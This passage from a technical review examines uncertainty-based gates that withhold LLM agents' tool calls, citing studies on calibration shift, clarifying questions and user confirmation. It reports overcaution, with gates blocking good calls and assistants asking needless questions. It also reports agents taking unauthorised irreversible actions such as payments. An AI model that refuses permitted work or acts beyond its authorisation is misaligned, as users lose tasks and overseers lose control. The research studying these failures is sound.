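| Method | Good calls blocked (target 5%) | False calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| T-Lens | 18.8% | 72.3% |
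| Entropy | 15.5% | 58.5% |
| G-NLL | 10.5% | 34.5% |
| P(True) | 18.7% | 62.6% |
| Trained probe | 20.8% | 76.0% |

Every method blocked at least twice as many good calls as intended. Good calls on live prompts got more suspicious scores than good calls on the experts' prompts, so thresholds meant to block 5 percent of good calls were much too strict. The gates also stopped more false calls, but they blocked too many good calls for each one. With T-Lens's figures, the gate would block 169 good calls and stop 29 false ones on the invented day, so it would be worth using only if a false call did almost six times as much harm as a blocked good one.

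A developer can notice such a shift without labelling any calls, by watching the share that the gate withholds. In the invented day's traffic, that share would jump from 7 to 21 percent. A rise in false calls could also cause a jump, so someone would have to look at a sample of the withheld calls. If the threshold is the problem, the developer can set it again using good calls from live traffic.

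Kamath, Jia and Liang found in 2020 that confidence is also unreliable in question answering when the questions come from a new source. They trained a separate model to predict the errors, and it did so better when its training data included some questions from outside the original source.

Terven and colleagues tested a learned selector. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-14B on 8,000 candidate answers to predict which were correct, then calibrated it on TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector released 31 percent of answers, of which 14.5 percent were wrong, while the calibrated P(True) filter released 20 percent, of which 23 percent were wrong. They then applied the selector unchanged to NQ-Open, which is drawn from Natural Questions. If the selector's probabilities were calibrated, no more than 35 percent of released answers would be wrong at a threshold of 0.65, and no more than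 15 percent at 0.85.

| Threshold | Most errors expected | Errors on TriviaQA | Errors on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 16.2% | 45.7% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

On NQ-Open, the selector still ranked answers better than the P(True) filter did, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, but it earned fewer points than a system that never answered. A check of some of the answers found that strict grading had rejected correct ones. Correcting those grades reduced the loss but didn't turn it into a gain.

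Terven and colleagues also tried to teach the answering model itself to abstain, using reinforcement learning with the same scoring rule. The results varied so much between training runs that none of the changes they tested consistently helped.

### One threshold for several kinds of task

A single threshold can also fail because the app's tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that on simple requests two good calls score 0.1 and 0.2 and a bad one scores 0.3. On complicated requests, where the model is less certain, two good calls score 0.5 and 0.6 and a bad one scores 0.7. Within each group, the bad call scores highest, so the AUROC is 1.0. Combining the groups gives eight pairs of one bad call and one good call. The bad call at 0.7 scores above all four good calls, but the one at 0.3 scores above only two, so the AUROC falls to 6/8, or 0.75. Any threshold that stops the bad call at 0.3 also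 blocks both good calls on complicated requests.

Averaging the AUROCs of separate tests would therefore hide the problem, so Ye and colleagues tested mixtures of BFCL tasks. When the model had several functions to choose from, the average negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.74 on tasks that needed one call and 0.74 on tasks that needed several, but 0.71 on the two together. G-NLL showed no such drop, with 0.76 on each and 0.77 on the mixture.

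The proposed call names a tool, so a developer can give each tool its own threshold. Chow's rule recommends this, because errors on a payment and on a lookup have different consequences. But each threshold needs its own calibration calls. With 20 good calls for a tool and a 5 percent target, the bound is 2/21, or 9.5 percent. A reasonable compromise is to group tools by how much harm they can do, for example into read-only, reversible and irreversible tools.

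### Asking a clarifying question

When the detector blocks a good call, the harm to the user depends on what the app does next. The user loses a few seconds if the app asks a short question and then makes the call, but loses the whole task if the app refuses.

A question helps only if the user has the missing information. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) recommends asking the user when the goal is unclear, and checking with a tool when the goal is clear but the right action isn't. The labelling instructions in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) say not to ask as a cautious default, and to admit inability when no realistic question would help. For example, a missing timer duration is worth asking about, but no answer from the user would make a money-transfer tool fit a refund request.

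In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) took requests that models could serve with real tools and removed either a detail from the request or a needed tool. When the models could consult a person, they completed substantially more of the requests with missing details. Consulting a person did not help when a tool was missing, even for tasks a person could easily do, such as telling a joke.

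Small models can ask too many questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a second model, the clarifier, to an 8-billion-parameter assistant that served simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The clarifier could ask the customer a question after each tool call.

| Clarifier | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
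|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, as released | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 1.3 | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, as released | 2.7 | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, as released | 3.9 | 18.1% |
| None, but with the customer's full wishes given at the start | 0 | 18.0% |

Training rewarded each question according to how much the customer's answer raised the probability the model assigned to the customer's true goal. Asking nothing earned zero, so the model had no reason to ask uninformative questions. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier did about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 and asked a third as many questions. But it added only about two completed tasks out of 115 in the shop and one or two out of 50 at the airline. Even when it was given the customer's full wishes, the assistant completed only 18 percent of the tasks, so missing details caused few of its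 failures. Across five assistants, the trained clarifier raised the average completion rate from 23.6 to 27.3 percent.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, compared asking the user with other actions at 1,036 points in simulated tasks. At each point, they copied the state of the environment and tried each available action: asking, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. They scored each outcome by task success, with deductions for interaction and for unauthorised irreversible actions. Always asking scored 0.165 below the best fixed choice, on a scale where completing a task is worth 1. The only worse choice was always making the irreversible change, which scored 0.210 below the best.

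They then trained a small controller to choose among the actions. When it overrode the assistant at 93 percent of decision points, the benchmark score fell by 0.071. A rule that returned control to the assistant after the controller made the same choice three times in a row cut the overrides to 23 percent, and the score rose by 0.034. But unauthorised irreversible actions became more common in every such test with published figures. A controller that helps an assistant finish more tasks may still need a separate check on payments and deletions.

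### Replying without a tool

When the app withholds a call, the simplest alternative is to give a plain reply. The app can run the model again without its tools, which may take several seconds on a phone, or show a fixed message immediately.

A plain reply may even be better when the model can answer from memory. Wu and colleagues compared answers with and without a web search on 500 questions. Without searching, GPT-OSS-120B gave highly factual answers to 150 of them, and searching made 48 of those answers worse. On the other 350 questions, searching improved 44 percent of the answers. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the average score was 0.58 without a search and 0.70 with one. Blocking a useful search can therefore make a small model's answers worse, while a needless search costs little money. GPT-5.5's searches for all 500 questions cost $0.94 in one setup and $5.80 in another, or at most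 about a cent per question.

The search tool fitted the questions in these tests, but when no offered tool fits a request for current information, the model is likely to invent an answer if it replies in plain text, so the app should say that it has no suitable tool. The reasons that T-Lens gives can help with the wording and indicate when the gate is likely to be wrong. On BFCL, 83 percent of the withheld calls that T-Lens flagged for incomplete information were false calls. When the only reasons were entropy, general uncertainty or conflicting evidence, 51 percent were false calls, so asking the user to confirm makes more sense than refusing.

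### Passing the request on

When a router withholds a call, a natural next step is to send the request to a larger model on a server. On the invented day, the app would send it 66 requests, about 7 percent of those that led to a call. If the larger model handled the 45 good ones correctly, blocking a good call would only add some delay, a server fee and some loss of privacy. There is little direct evidence for this benefit because studies of withheld calls mostly measure the gate, not what happens to the request afterward.

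A larger model may also fail to notice that a tool is missing. Treviño and colleagues removed a tool that the request needed, then asked models from 2024 whether they had the right tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the problem 70 percent of the time, Llama 70B 36 percent, GPT-4o 6 percent, and Llama's 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions 2 percent each. A server model with the same unsuitable tools could repeat the false call, so handing over a request is more promising when the server has tools that the phone lacks.

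For an irreversible action, the app can ask the user to approve the call. The interruption has a cost f whether the call is good or bad, so Chow's rule takes a slightly different form. Running the call without asking is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_w < f, or

p > 1 − f / c_w

If a false payment is 99 times as bad as an interruption, the app should ask before paying unless p is above about 0.99. If a false lookup is no worse than an interruption, the app should never ask before a lookup.

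Current scores rarely justify that much confidence. When Ye and colleagues mixed false calls with calls on solvable requests, only about 95 percent of the least uncertain tenth of calls were correct. About a quarter of all calls in one of those mixtures were bad. If bad calls were as rare as on the invented day, about 99.3 percent of the least uncertain tenth would be correct, just enough to skip the question. A gate would then spare the user roughly one payment confirmation in ten, so confirming every payment is simpler and adds few confirmations.
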